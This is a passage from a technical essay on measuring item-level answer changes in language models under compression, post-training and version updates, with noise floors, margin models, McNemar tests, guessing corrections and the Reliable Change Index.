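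The test set was the first 200 items from each of 12 public tests, 2,400 decisions in all. The researchers restarted the server with identical settings, switched the engine (the program that runs the model), processed items eight at a time instead of one at a time, and swapped a kernel, a low-level routine for one part of the calculation. The software had been choosing that kernel based on which other packages were installed, without reporting its choice. The table counts any change in the chosen option as a flip, including a change from one wrong option to another.

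| What changed | Flips, Clef-flash | Flips, Clef |
|---|---|---|
| Restart, llama.cpp engine, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM engine, 16-bit | 0 | 4 |
| Restart, vLLM, 8-bit | 5 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, 4-bit | 20 | 22 |
| Original engine to llama.cpp, 16-bit | 6 | 16 |
| Original engine to vLLM, 16-bit | 8 | 13 |
| Batch of one to batch of eight | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel | 10 | 14 |
| 16-bit to 8-bit, llama.cpp | 21 | 25 |
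| 16-bit to 8-bit, vLLM | 51 | 39 |
| 16-bit to 4-bit, llama.cpp | 139 | 84 |
| 16-bit to 4-bit, vLLM | 139 | 136 |

Compression to 4 bits flips far more decisions than anything else. The flip rate formula from the first section, which also works with more than two possible answers, estimates how many of these flips reflect a real difference between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions. The 4-bit version of Clef-flash on vLLM has a floor of 20 flips, and the 16-bit version has a floor of 0. Subtracting their average, 10, from the 139 flips between the versions leaves 129. For Clef, the same calculation leaves 123 of 136. So about nine tenths of these flips are real, compared with about a tenth for BERT-Base and BERT-Large.

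Even 8-bit compression had a measurable effect. The 8-bit version of Clef-flash on vLLM flipped 51 decisions, while a restart of the 16-bit version flipped none. Before analysing the results, Blagojevich and Sunderland had predicted that the 8-bit version would flip no more than the restart. A change of engine mattered less than 8-bit compression, though they had expected it to matter at least as much.

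The right floor for a comparison is the one measured on the same build, meaning the same model at the same precision on the same engine. The 8-bit version of Clef-flash on llama.cpp flips 21 decisions, none of which came from restarting, because llama.cpp gave exactly the same output after every restart. Those flips could be mistaken for noise if they were compared with the 20 from restarting the 4-bit version on vLLM. A researcher also cannot guess one build's floor from another's. On vLLM, Clef-flash's floor rises from 0 to 5 to 20 flips as precision falls, while Clef's goes from 4 to 0 to 22.

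One repeat may not be enough to measure the floor. On its third start, the 4-bit Clef differed from the second start on 4 decisions and from the first on 22. Comparing only the last two starts would have underestimated the floor by a factor of more than five. The cause is unknown, although the first start compiled its program from scratch and the later two loaded a saved copy. All of these floors come from one machine and one family of models, and other hardware may behave differently.

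The overall count of flips was much steadier. The three starts of 4-bit Clef flipped 137, 139 and 137 decisions relative to the original model on its original engine. Since the first two starts differed from each other on only 22 decisions, they must share at least 127 flips. A list of flipped items from this comparison would therefore stay mostly the same if someone repeated the experiment.

### Why near-ties flip

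A simple model explains which answers flip. Let $m$ be the lead of the original model's top option, that is, its score minus the runner-up's. Compression adds a disturbance $\varepsilon$ to this lead, and the answer flips when the disturbance is negative and larger than the lead. If the disturbances follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right),$$

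where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. An exact tie flips half the time. An answer with a lead of $\sigma$ flips 16% of the time, one with $2\sigma$ about 2.3%, and one with $3\sigma$ about 0.1%.

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested this on reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models or select their best outputs. Here the lead is the gap between the scores of two answers. They estimated $\sigma$ on half of the test pairs and predicted the flips on the other half, which avoids circular analysis. Across 30 combinations of model and 4-bit method, 89% to 100% of the flips had leads below $2\sigma$. The formula predicted too many flips for every combination, typically by 20 to 45%. It did worse on general language models asked to choose between two answers. For one, it predicted that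 23.6% of the choices would flip, but 37.6% did, because even choices with leads of three to five $\sigma$ sometimes flipped.

The curve fits well in *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026), which examined two models that fill in many words at once. When the lead was below 0.1, the chosen word flipped 47% of the time in one model and 51% in the other, close to the predicted 50%. With $\sigma$ fitted to the data, the curve was off by an average of 0.1 percentage points for the first model and 0.8 for the second.

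Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models with their originals. Among words with a small lead, the disturbance reduced the lead about as often as it increased it, so a mean of zero is reasonable. Most compression methods also affected the leads much as random noise of the same size did. For small disturbances, she derives the total flip rate as

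$$\text{flip rate} \approx \tfrac12\,\rho(0)\,\mathbb{E}|\varepsilon|,$$

where $\rho(0)$ measures how densely the leads crowd near zero and $\mathbb{E}|\varepsilon|$ is the average size of the disturbance. The number of flips therefore depends on the test as well as on the compression. For the model in *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), 4% of the items from its own family of tasks had a lead below 1, against 59% of the items in public test sets. The same compression flipped more decisions on the public sets.

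This explains why flipped items are unusual even when scoring involves no randomness. Suppose a test has leads spread evenly from 0 to $10\sigma$, and each model, original and compressed, always repeats its own answers when rerun. About 4% of the items flip. Items with leads below $2\sigma$ make up 20% of the test but 98% of the flips. Studying the flips therefore means studying near-ties, and rerunning the models will select the same items again.

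The Clef results show the same concentration. The original Clef-flash gave its top option a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of the full set of 31,275 questions. Those questions contained 86% of the flips in the 4-bit vLLM version and all of them in the 8-bit llama.cpp version. Flips caused by rounding errors are also concentrated among near-ties. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that these errors can swap the two most probable words when two runs at temperature zero diverge on different hardware.

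The first section's remedy, matching flipped items with unflipped ones of similar correctness probability, doesn't work here because deterministic scoring makes that probability always 0 or 1, so it can't identify near-ties. Researchers should instead match items on the original model's lead. Otherwise, anything they find on flipped items, including differences they trace to parts of a converted network, may simply reflect uncertainty.

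A flip under one compression is also a fairly weak predictor of a flip under another. In the example with evenly spread leads, a second copy with an independent disturbance of the same size would flip only 29% of the items that the first copy flipped, compared with 4% of all items. Most of a list of "questions that 4-bit models get wrong" would therefore not apply to the second copy. Singh found a related instability when he compared two 4-bit methods on eight combinations of model and test, using five samples of calibration text. In five of the eight combinations, changing the sample reversed which method scored higher. Supporting a claim about a compression method therefore requires several compressed copies, just as supporting a claim about model size requires several training seeds.

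The margin model also explains why flip counts from different sources can't simply be added. On vLLM, 8-bit compression flipped 51 of Clef-flash's decisions, and moving the 16-bit model from its original engine to vLLM flipped 8. Making both changes at once flipped 47, fewer than compression alone. For Clef, the corresponding counts were 39, 13 and 33. One change can push an answer across the decision boundary and the other can push it back. If the two effects are independent, their variances add, so 51 and 8 should combine to about 52 flips, not 59. The observed 47 is even lower, perhaps by luck. Subtracting the engine's flips from the total would therefore miscount the flips caused by compression, and Blagojevich and Sunderland advise comparing the 8-bit and 16-bit models on the same engine.

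Some flips are far from ties. The 4-bit vLLM version of Clef-flash flipped 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the original was at least 90% confident. Such flips should be rare under the margin model, so they are the best ones to read when looking for specific damage. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that compression to 3 or 4 bits disproportionately affects certain examples. But a flip needn't reveal a new weakness. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) found that compressed models working as agents mostly repeated mistakes the originals already made occasionally, and only 0.18% of the failures were new.

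Random noise is a useful null baseline for testing whether compression has a special effect. Khan and T used disagreement between an 8-bit copy of a model and a rougher 4-bit copy to guess which answers were wrong. They then replaced the 4-bit rounding with random noise of the same size, and this worked about as well. The results varied too much between noise seeds to rule out a small difference, but they gave no evidence that the disagreement was informative because of rounding in particular.

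### Worse, or only different

A compressed model can change without getting worse. Kübler and colleagues compared two 8-bit versions of Llama-3.1 8B with the original on about 25,000 items. One version stores the parameters and intermediate results at 8 bits. The other keeps the original parameters and uses 8 bits for the model's working record of the text it has read.

| Version | Churn | Negative flips | Positive flips |
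|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit parameters and intermediate results | 8.71% | 1,095 | 1,106 |
| 8-bit record of the text | 9.03% | 1,241 | 1,042 |

The two versions have nearly equal churn, but only the second got worse, losing 0.79 points of accuracy. Kübler's group use a one-sided form of McNemar's test, which gives the probability of at least 1,241 negative flips out of 2,283 if negative and positive flips were equally likely. That probability is about 1 in 59,000. A rule that rejects any model with more than 5% churn would reject both versions, and a rule that allows up to 2 points of lost accuracy would accept both.

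Pooling all the items can hide a loss of accuracy on a single benchmark. A third version had 577 negative and 549 positive flips overall, which is unremarkable, but it had 17 negative and 4 positive flips on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Because GPQA was picked as the worst of six benchmarks, testing it as if it were the only one would be circular analysis. The researchers therefore simulated coin tosses for all six, picked the worst result each time, and counted how often it was as bad as the real one. This happened in 1.4% of the simulations.

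Counting repeated runs as separate items can also exaggerate the evidence for a difference. Suppose a comparison gives 9 negative and 6 positive flips, and ten runs of both models produce the same answers each time. Adding up the runs gives 90 and 60, which raises McNemar's statistic from 0.6 to 6, above the usual threshold of 3.84, although the repeats contain no new information. Kübler and colleagues avoid this by averaging each model's scores on each item across runs before taking the difference. To get a p-value, they randomly reverse the sign of each item's difference many times and count how often the average loss is at least as large as the observed one.

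If the test finds no loss, the model may still have got worse. Zhuang, Li and Fan, in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, give a formula for the smallest accuracy change that a comparison can reliably detect. With 12% churn and 1,000 items, it comes to about 3 points. To show that two models are equally accurate, Singh asks developers to name a tolerance $t$ in advance and then run two tests, one to rule out a loss larger than $t$ and one to rule out a gain larger than $t$. If the true difference is zero, the number of items needed for an 80% chance of success is about

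$$n = \left(\frac{2.93\sqrt{\text{churn}}}{t}\right)^2.$$

At 12% churn, a tolerance of 2 points requires about 2,600 items and a tolerance of 1 point about 10,300. Singh's figures, 1,855 and 7,420, are too low because he uses 2.49 in place of 2.93, which gives each test an 80% chance of success but gives both together only about 60%. Among the older compressed models in his collection, 27% of the comparisons showed a significant difference and 5% showed equivalence within 2 points. Most of the rest could show neither. He also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none came with a tolerance stated beforehand.

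Kübler's team argue that McNemar's test should replace churn as the measure of degradation, because there is no principled null hypothesis for the number of flips. They are right about degradation, but a measured noise floor provides the missing baseline for judging whether the model changed. On the full question set, the 4-bit llama.cpp version of Clef got 436 questions wrong that the original had right, and 430 right that the original had wrong. Another 134 answers moved from one wrong option to another. McNemar's test detects no loss of accuracy, yet 1,000 answers changed in total, compared with 156 when only the engine changed.

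Whether such changes matter depends on how people use the model. Shewale and colleagues compressed a reward model and found 60 negative and 59 positive flips among 2,985 decisions. When the original and compressed versions each picked the best of 64 solutions to 1,000 mathematics problems, they chose different solutions on half of them, partly because of tied scores. But the final answer differed on only 4.5% of the problems.

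The balance between negative and positive flips can also shift from one test to another. Shewale's team had four small reward models choose between correct solutions and wrong ones written to be persuasive. The crudest of the 4-bit methods produced 146 negative flips and 54 positive. Another method made two reward models from a different family harder to fool, with 13 negative flips and 41 positive.

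## Knowledge lost and gained in post-training

Unlike compression, post-training is meant to change how a model behaves. It includes any training that follows pretraining, such as teaching a model to follow instructions or to reason step by step. Ideally it adds skills without erasing what the model already knew. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* by using 12 public benchmarks to test models before and after post-training, in nearly 30 combinations of model and training. They call the share of items that go from right to wrong *forgetting* and the share that go from wrong to right *backward transfer*.

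Researchers usually measure forgetting as a drop in average accuracy, so a gain on one item can offset a loss on another. Harmon and colleagues object that facts aren't interchangeable. Learning about one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. Counting lost and gained items separately can reveal losses that the average hides. Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model lost 7.6% of the items and gained 6.2% during further pretraining on code, after a correction for guessing.

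The argument is sound, but the count says little about knowledge until someone subtracts the flips that luck would cause.

### The correction for guessing

Nearly all the benchmarks are multiple choice, so a model can get an item right by luck before training and wrong afterwards without having forgotten anything. To correct for this, the researchers assume the model either knows the answer or guesses uniformly among the $k$ options.

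Under this assumption every wrong answer is a failed guess. Guesses fail $k-1$ times for every time they succeed, so a model with accuracy $a$ gets this share of the items right by luck:

$$x=\frac{1-a}{k-1}.$$

With four options and 80% accuracy, 20% of the answers are wrong, another 6.7% are lucky, and the model knows the remaining 73.3%. In general it knows

$$a-x=\frac{ka-1}{k-1}.$$

This is the ceiling on forgetting, since a model can't lose more knowledge than it had before training. The same expression with the accuracy after training gives the ceiling on backward transfer. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a study of ways to mark multiple-choice tests, describes exams that use the same arithmetic, deducting $1/(k-1)$ of a point for each wrong answer so that guessing gains nothing on average.

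For luck alone to cause forgetting, the model must guess right before training and answer wrongly afterwards. Harmon and colleagues multiply the two rates:

$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}).$$

They subtract this from the measured forgetting and set negative results to zero. The chance term for backward transfer is identical.

The paper's worked example miscalculates the corrected forgetting. Accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, and 10% of the items go from right to wrong. The chance term is $0.2/3\times0.3=0.02$, so the corrected forgetting is 8%, but the paper gives "about 6%". The later version, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), published at the machine learning conference ICLR, repeats the error. The example also doesn't fit the guessing assumption. If accuracy falls by 10 points and only 10% of the items go from right to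 wrong, then no item went from wrong to right, but a model that guesses again would get some of the items it first got wrong right the second time.

### What an unchanged model would score

A more serious problem is that the formula's last factor, $1-a_{\text{post}}$, is the error rate over all items, but lucky guesses happen only on items the model doesn't know. If training hasn't taught the model the answer, it guesses again and is wrong with probability $(k-1)/k$, which is higher than its overall error rate.

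Suppose a model fits the assumption, has 60% accuracy on a four-option test, and doesn't change. It gets 13.3% of the items right by luck. On a second run it gets three quarters of those wrong, so 10% of all items go from right to wrong. The formula subtracts only $13.3\%\times40\%=5.3\%$, so the model appears to have forgotten 4.7% of the items and learned another 4.7%.

A better correction is possible with the data already collected. If the assumption holds, the model is wrong both times only on items where it guesses both times. On those items, two wrong answers are $k-1$ times as common as a right answer followed by a wrong one. Chance forgetting is therefore $W/(k-1)$, where $W$ is the share of items that are wrong both times. In the example, $W$ is 30%, so this correction subtracts the full 10%.

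Even this version fails if the model sometimes works out the right answer and sometimes doesn't. The researchers sampled answers at temperature 0.6, so an item whose probability of a correct answer stays at 0.7 goes from right to wrong in $0.7\times0.3=21\%$ of comparisons. On a four-option test of such items, both versions of the correction subtract only 3 points. The remaining 18% would count as "moderate" forgetting (10% to 20%) on the paper's scale.

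Partial knowledge also produces such flips. A model that can rule out two of four options and guesses between the other two goes from right to wrong 25% of the time, compared with 18.75% for blind guessing. Educators have long complained that right-or-wrong marking misses partial knowledge. *Check The Scoreboard* gave 31 language models credit for ruling out wrong options, which changed their ranking more than rewording the ordinary prompt did.

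Models don't guess uniformly either, though this matters less. *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It* (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini 198 difficult science questions with the options in different positions. The model chose a wrong answer in position D about 10% of the time, compared with 20% to 25% for the other positions. If a model guesses the first three options 30% of the time each and the last 10%, and the right answers are spread evenly, it goes from right to wrong on 18% of its guesses, slightly below the 18.75% for uniform guessing.

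### No model was compared with itself

Running one model twice and computing its "forgetting" between the runs would measure these effects directly, but neither version of the paper reports this comparison. The 2026 version reports at least three runs of each test with different random seeds, and the overall forgetting figures usually vary by well under one point. This repeatability doesn't rule out noise, because the number of flips caused by noise is repeatable too. Comparing the two identical models in the first section would show a loss of about 108 of 1,000 items every time.

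INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, is the closest to a null baseline, because the authors suspect that this training left it largely unchanged. After the correction, it lost 1.3% of the items and gained 1.4%. On free-response mathematics, which has no answer options to guess from, it lost 4.0% and gained 6.1%. If the model didn't change, these figures are entirely noise, and a weaker model that is unsure of more items would probably produce more of it.

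INTELLECT-2 also provides a rough test of the guessing assumption. If we treat the benchmarks as one large four-option test, the published ceilings imply an accuracy of about 84%, and the losses before correction come to about 2%. An unchanged model that guessed afresh on everything it didn't know would lose about 4% by chance. Apparently the model often repeats its wrong answers instead of guessing again, in which case the correction based on $W$ would subtract too much. The published formula subtracts too little if models guess afresh, but may subtract about enough if they repeat their wrong answers. Accuracy figures can't distinguish these cases, but a comparison of two existing runs of each model could, without further computation.

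Harmon and colleagues did use the repeated runs for a different check. They counted an item only if two runs agreed before training and two agreed afterwards. This reduces noise but doesn't eliminate it. For an unchanged item with a 0.7 probability of a correct answer, false forgetting falls from 21% to 13%. At 0.5 it stays at 25%, but only a quarter of such items pass the filter, so they have less effect on the overall rate. If the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly on half the test's items and is always right on the rest, false forgetting falls from 12.5% to 5%.

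The filtered measure correlated closely with the chance-adjusted one across the tests. That alone is weak evidence, since noise would raise both measures on tests with many uncertain items. The results for models trained to reason are stronger evidence, because they hardly changed under the filter. If most of these models' forgetting had been noise, the filter should have reduced it noticeably, so much of it is probably real.

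Repeated sampling avoids the guessing assumption. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) defines forgetting as a fall in the probability that a model answers a problem correctly, which it estimates from several answers. A run of lucky guesses quickly becomes unlikely as the number of answers grows. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a model guessing among five options has about a one in ten million chance of being right ten times out of ten.

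### Which findings depend on the correction

Because forgetting and backward transfer have the same chance term, it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A large gap between them therefore can't come from a faulty correction. These are some of the overall results:

| Training | Model | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 6.4% | 5.1% |
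| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 Instruct 32B | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| Reasoning, from a base model | QwQ 32B | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, little data | LIMO 32B | 2.6% | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, much data | OpenThinker2 32B | 2.9% | 5.3% |
| Mathematics, from an instruction-tuned model, much data | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8% | 4.2% |

(A base model has had only pretraining. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of requests and good responses.)

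The gains in mathematics depend least on the correction for guessing. On free-response problems, which don't need it, QwQ gained 54.8% of the items and lost 1.1%. OpenMath2's heavy losses on other subjects are just as clear. One attempt to limit forgetting by *merging*, which averages a model's parameters from before and after training, also clearly failed. When the researchers merged OpenThinker3 with the model it came from, the result often repeated words or phrases without reaching an answer.

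The researchers acknowledge, however, that a real loss of right answers isn't necessarily a loss of knowledge. The Nemotron code models often put their answers inside Python code, and some models replied with a number where the test wanted a letter. Using another language model to extract the answers reduced the most extreme results but left the overall pattern intact. Prompts also affected the results. Base models saw worked examples before each question, while instruction-tuned models saw only instructions. When the researchers removed the examples for the code-trained base models, forgetting appeared much larger. The gains may not reflect new knowledge either, and the researchers attribute much of the improvement over base models to better instruction following.

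This also complicates the finding that forgetting is worst in culture and general knowledge. With instruction tuning, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost 15.2% of the culture items and gained 3.0%. The guessing correction can't explain a 12-point gap, but the change of prompt might. The culture category also has only two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films.

The finding that larger models forget less depends much more on the correction. The table below shows forgetting after instruction tuning for four sizes of Qwen2.5. The first and last columns of percentages are rough estimates from the published figures, again treating the benchmarks as one four-option test.

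| Parameters | Before correction | Published correction | Correction based on $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 12.9% | 8.5% | 5.4% |
| 7 billion | 11.1% | 8.2% | 5.4% |
| 14 billion | 9.6% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| 32 billion | 8.0% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

Before correction, forgetting falls by nearly 5 points from the smallest model to the largest. With the published correction it falls by less than 2 points, and with the correction based on $W$ it barely changes until the largest size. Larger models know more of the answers, so they have fewer lucky guesses to lose, which may explain much of the trend. The trend is stronger in the s1.1 models, which had a little reasoning training. Their forgetting, with the published correction, falls from 7.7% at 7 billion parameters to 3.9% at 32 billion. There was little trend after further pretraining on code, where forgetting was 6.8%, 7.6%, 8.0% and 6.4% across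 the four sizes.

The smallest amounts of forgetting are the hardest to interpret. LIMO's 2.6% is only twice INTELLECT-2's 1.3%, and without a rerun we can't tell how much of it is noise. Noise also complicates the claim that counting items uncovers more forgetting than comparing averages, because counting items would show more forgetting even if the model hadn't changed.

The paper's main conclusion, that ordinary post-training causes much less forgetting than earlier studies of sequential training suggested, is better supported. Sampling noise and awkward answer formats mostly make forgetting look larger than it is, so removing them would strengthen the conclusion. However, the count understates forgetting by missing items that a model has forgotten but guesses right. With four options and uniform guessing, it would miss a quarter of newly forgotten items, so a measured loss of 5% or 10%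 would still not be catastrophic after correction.

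## Question-level change between model versions

A new version of a language model usually scores higher than the old one, but it can still fail on items the old one got right. Engineers have studied these negative flips since 2021, mostly to prevent them. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists the usual remedies, such as training the new model to imitate the old one, or keeping both models and choosing between their answers on each item. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) links negative flips in image classifiers to small margins between the top categories, which resemble the near-ties that flip when a model is compressed.

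In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) objects that this literature counts flips from single answers. He tested two pairs of small models (Llama 3 and 3.1, and Qwen 2.5 and 3) on 2,000 multiple-choice items from MMLU-Pro, 500 each in physics, law, psychology and economics. Each model answered each item ten times at temperature 0.7. The study of post-training lacked this kind of repetition.

### The Reliable Change Index

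To decide which items had changed, Cacioli borrowed a tool from clinical psychology. Jacobson and Truax proposed the Reliable Change Index in 1991 to tell whether a therapy patient's score had moved by more than measurement error. Here the item takes the place of the patient, and its score is the share of its ten answers that are right. If $p_1$ is the old version's score and $p_2$ the new version's, then

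$$\mathrm{RCI}=\frac{p_2-p_1}{S_{\text{diff}}},\qquad S_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SEM}_1^2+\mathrm{SEM}_2^2},\qquad \mathrm{SEM}=\mathrm{SD}\sqrt{1-r}.$$

SD is the standard deviation of a model's scores across items. The reliability $r$ is the correlation between scores from two random halves of the ten answers, adjusted because each half has only five answers. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the usual 5% threshold.

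| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Items reliably improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Items reliably worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Items with no reliable change | 78.7% | 72.0% |
| Median shift among changed items | 0.5 | 0.9 |

In one pair of model versions, 21% of the items changed, and in the other, 28% did, although average accuracy rose by less than 3 points in both.

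Cacioli then compared the index with single answers at temperature zero for the Llama pair. Single answers missed 179 of the 425 items that the index marked as changed (42%). Of the 329 items they flagged as flips, 83 (25%) showed no reliable change on the index. This 25% is a share of the flagged items, not of the unchanged items, as he writes in his abstract. Single answers flagged about 5% of the roughly 1,570 items that the index marked as unchanged.

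Some of the misses aren't errors, because an item whose probability of a correct answer drops from 0.9 to 0.6 will normally still be answered correctly at temperature zero. The comparison also uses the index as ground truth, though the index is sometimes wrong.

### False alarms on uncertain items

The index uses one error term for every item, 0.085 for the Llama pair. This figure is low because both models are nearly always right or nearly always wrong on most items, where ten answers carry little noise. For an item with a correctness probability of 0.5, the difference between two ten-answer scores has a standard error of

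$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{10}+\frac{0.5\times0.5}{10}}\approx0.22.$$

With an error term of 0.085, any change above 0.167 counts as reliable. Scores move in steps of 0.1, so a difference of two correct answers is enough. A question that both model versions have a 50% chance of answering correctly will show a difference at least that large about half the time.

Cacioli seems to have used a stricter threshold for some of his Llama results. The percentages in the table come to 426 changed items, but he also reports 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations, or 591. The likely reason is that he calculated the error term in two ways. His accuracy and consistency figures for all 2,000 items imply an error of about 0.107, which raises the threshold to 0.21 and so to three answers. For Qwen, both calculations lead to a threshold of two answers, and the counts agree. These are the false alarm rates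 for an item that hasn't changed:

| Correctness probability | Two-answer threshold | Three-answer threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 26% |
| 0.7 | 46% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 24% | 6% |
| 0.97 | 5% | 0.4% |

Cacioli acknowledges the single error term as a limitation, but argues that the main analysis is if anything cautious, because even more items changed reliably when he estimated the error separately for items of different difficulty. That doesn't follow, because separate error terms raise the threshold for uncertain items but lower it for items near 0 or 1, where one changed answer may then count as a reliable change. If more items are near the extremes, the total goes up even while false alarms among uncertain items go down.

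His better defence is the size of the changes. At least half of the 426 Llama items moved by 0.5 or more. If all 952 items in his main analysis had been coin tosses in both model versions, only about 39 would have moved that far. Such an item would move by 0.9, the median for Qwen, about four times in 100,000.

The published figures also limit how many false alarms there can be. Cacioli reports each model's intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in single answers that comes from differences between items. The rest is randomness within items, and it implies that $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a coin-toss item, averages only about 0.057 for the Llamas and 0.018 for the Qwens. With so little randomness, unchanged items should account for at most about 120 of the 426 Llama changes and 100 of the 560 Qwen changes. Real change would then affect at least 15% of all items for Llama and 23%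 for Qwen. (With the two-answer threshold, up to about 310 of Llama's 591 could be false.)

Question-level changes are differences between two particular models' answers to one fixed prompt. Repeating the prompt doesn't show how the answers would change if the question were reworded or a model were trained again. The seed-based baselines for BERT measured variation between training runs.

### What the permutation test holds fixed

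As a null baseline, Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and recounted the reliable changes. He reports that Llama's 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations both exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled counts, which was 229. For Qwen, the 95th percentile was 299, so the 306 improvements exceeded it but the 254 deteriorations didn't.

We can infer the shuffling method from the published figures. Suppose each shuffle randomly either swaps an item's ten old answers with its ten new answers as blocks or leaves them in place. A swap turns a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 into an equally reliable rise from 0.2 to 0.9, so the total number of changed items stays the same in every shuffle. Only the split between improvements and deteriorations varies, like heads and tails in coin tosses. The 95th percentile is about 299 heads for 560 tosses and about 230 for 426, almost exactly the published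 figures.

The test therefore checks whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other, as McNemar's test does. It can't show whether any item changed, because the shuffled data contain just as many changes as the real data. Qwen's 254 deteriorations fall below 299 because more items improved than deteriorated, so the shortfall isn't evidence that the deteriorations are noise.

Llama's result also mixes the two thresholds. With only 426 changes in total, improvements and deteriorations can't both exceed 229. Under the stricter threshold, there were about 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations, so neither exceeds 229. Under the looser threshold, the limit would be about 315, which the 321 improvements narrowly exceed but the 270 deteriorations don't.

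A baseline for change has to mix the two versions' answers. One way is to pool an item's 20 answers, ten from each version, and split them at random into two new groups of ten. If the item went from 6 right to 4, about two-thirds of the random splits produce a difference at least that large. If it went from 10 right to 1, about one split in 8,400 does. Splitting every item's answers many times and applying the index each time gives the number of changes to expect from luck.

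This overestimates the noise when many items have really changed. An item that went from 10 right to 0 has ten right answers in its pool of twenty, so it looks as if each version gets it right half the time, though both answered it consistently. The mixed groups from the BERT study avoid the problem. Each new group gets five answers from the old version and five from the new, so this item scores 5 in both groups and isn't counted as a deterioration. Subtracting the deteriorations between mixed groups from those between the real versions then gives a lower bound on the number of items that got worse, as it did for BERT. Cacioli has published his data, so anyone could run this check without running the models again.

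Others have already used his way of counting without a baseline of this kind. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* uses it to compare models with and without access to a chemistry simulator, and concludes that tools always bring some losses along with any gains. GPT-5.1 gained 62 items with the simulator and lost 32. But as the first section noted, 118 of the 200 items were unstable over four runs of GPT-5.1 with the simulator. Two of those runs would therefore differ on 59 to 79 items, with about 30 to 40 going in each direction, so a rerun alone might produce a loss of 32. A split of 62 to 32 is very unlikely to be chance, however, so the finding that the simulator helped GPT-5.1 overall still holds.

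### Sorting items by their old score

Cacioli also sorted the items by the old version's score. Of the 454 Llama items that scored 0.2 or less, 163 reliably improved and none got worse. Of the 187 that scored 0.8 or more, 105 got worse and none improved.

Sorting this way produces such a pattern even if nothing has changed. Suppose both versions answer every item correctly with probability 0.7. On the old version, about 15% of items will score 9 or 10 out of 10, and another 15% will score 5 or less. Both groups will average 7 on the new version, so the first will appear to lose about two correct answers and the second to gain about two.

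Two features of the analysis add to this. With a three-answer threshold, an item that scored 0.2 can't get reliably worse, so the zeros are guaranteed. Cacioli also excluded items that both versions always got wrong or always got right, so an item with an old score of 0 stayed in only if the new version got it right at least once. This inflates the share that improved.

He recognises part of the problem, which is that items near the floor can only go up and those near the ceiling can only go down. He argues that this can't explain why Llama lost ground in physics and Qwen in law, since regression is "domain-blind". But the two families may have started with high scores in different subjects, and a subject with more high scores has more room to fall. Average accuracy on all 500 items in each subject would be a cleaner test because it doesn't select items by score. To study change by difficulty,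 he could use a split-sample estimate, with half of the old answers used only to sort the items.

Another remedy is *shrinkage*, which pulls each noisy score towards the average. The beta-binomial model, which Cacioli names as a possible improvement, assumes that the items' correctness probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. An item with $x$ right answers out of $n$ then has an estimated correctness probability of

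$$\frac{x+\alpha}{n+\alpha+\beta},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the shape of the curve. Llama 3's figures imply values of about 0.10 and 0.18, which put most items close to 0 or 1. A score of 10 out of 10 shrinks to 0.98, while one right answer out of one shrinks to 0.86. Across the whole test, then, ten answers leave little regression to the mean, and noise alone can't account for most of the large falls among high-scoring items.

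The shape of the curve affects how much scores shrink. *Don't Pass@𝑘* uses a uniform curve, with $\alpha=\beta=1$, and shows that it ranks models in the same order as average accuracy. For these items, the uniform curve would shrink a perfect score to 0.92, which is too much. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a beta-binomial model fitted results from GAIA, a test of AI agents, better than a plain binomial did. Success rates on GAIA also cluster around two values.

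But shrinking each version's scores separately barely reduces the false alarms. A coin-toss item that scored 0.6 and then 0.4 shrinks to 0.59 and 0.40, so nearly all of the false drop remains. The statistical model also needs to describe the changes between versions. Assuming that many items didn't change, for instance, would pull small differences towards zero.

Statisticians disagree about whether such estimates need a further correction when a researcher picks out the items that changed most. Philip Dawid argued in 1994 that they don't, because a Bayesian estimate already takes all the data into account and so is the same whether the researcher chose the item beforehand or because of its result. Stephen Senn replied in 2008 that the bias depends on the model's prior assumptions. Lu and Deng (2016) derived a formula for the bias in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*.

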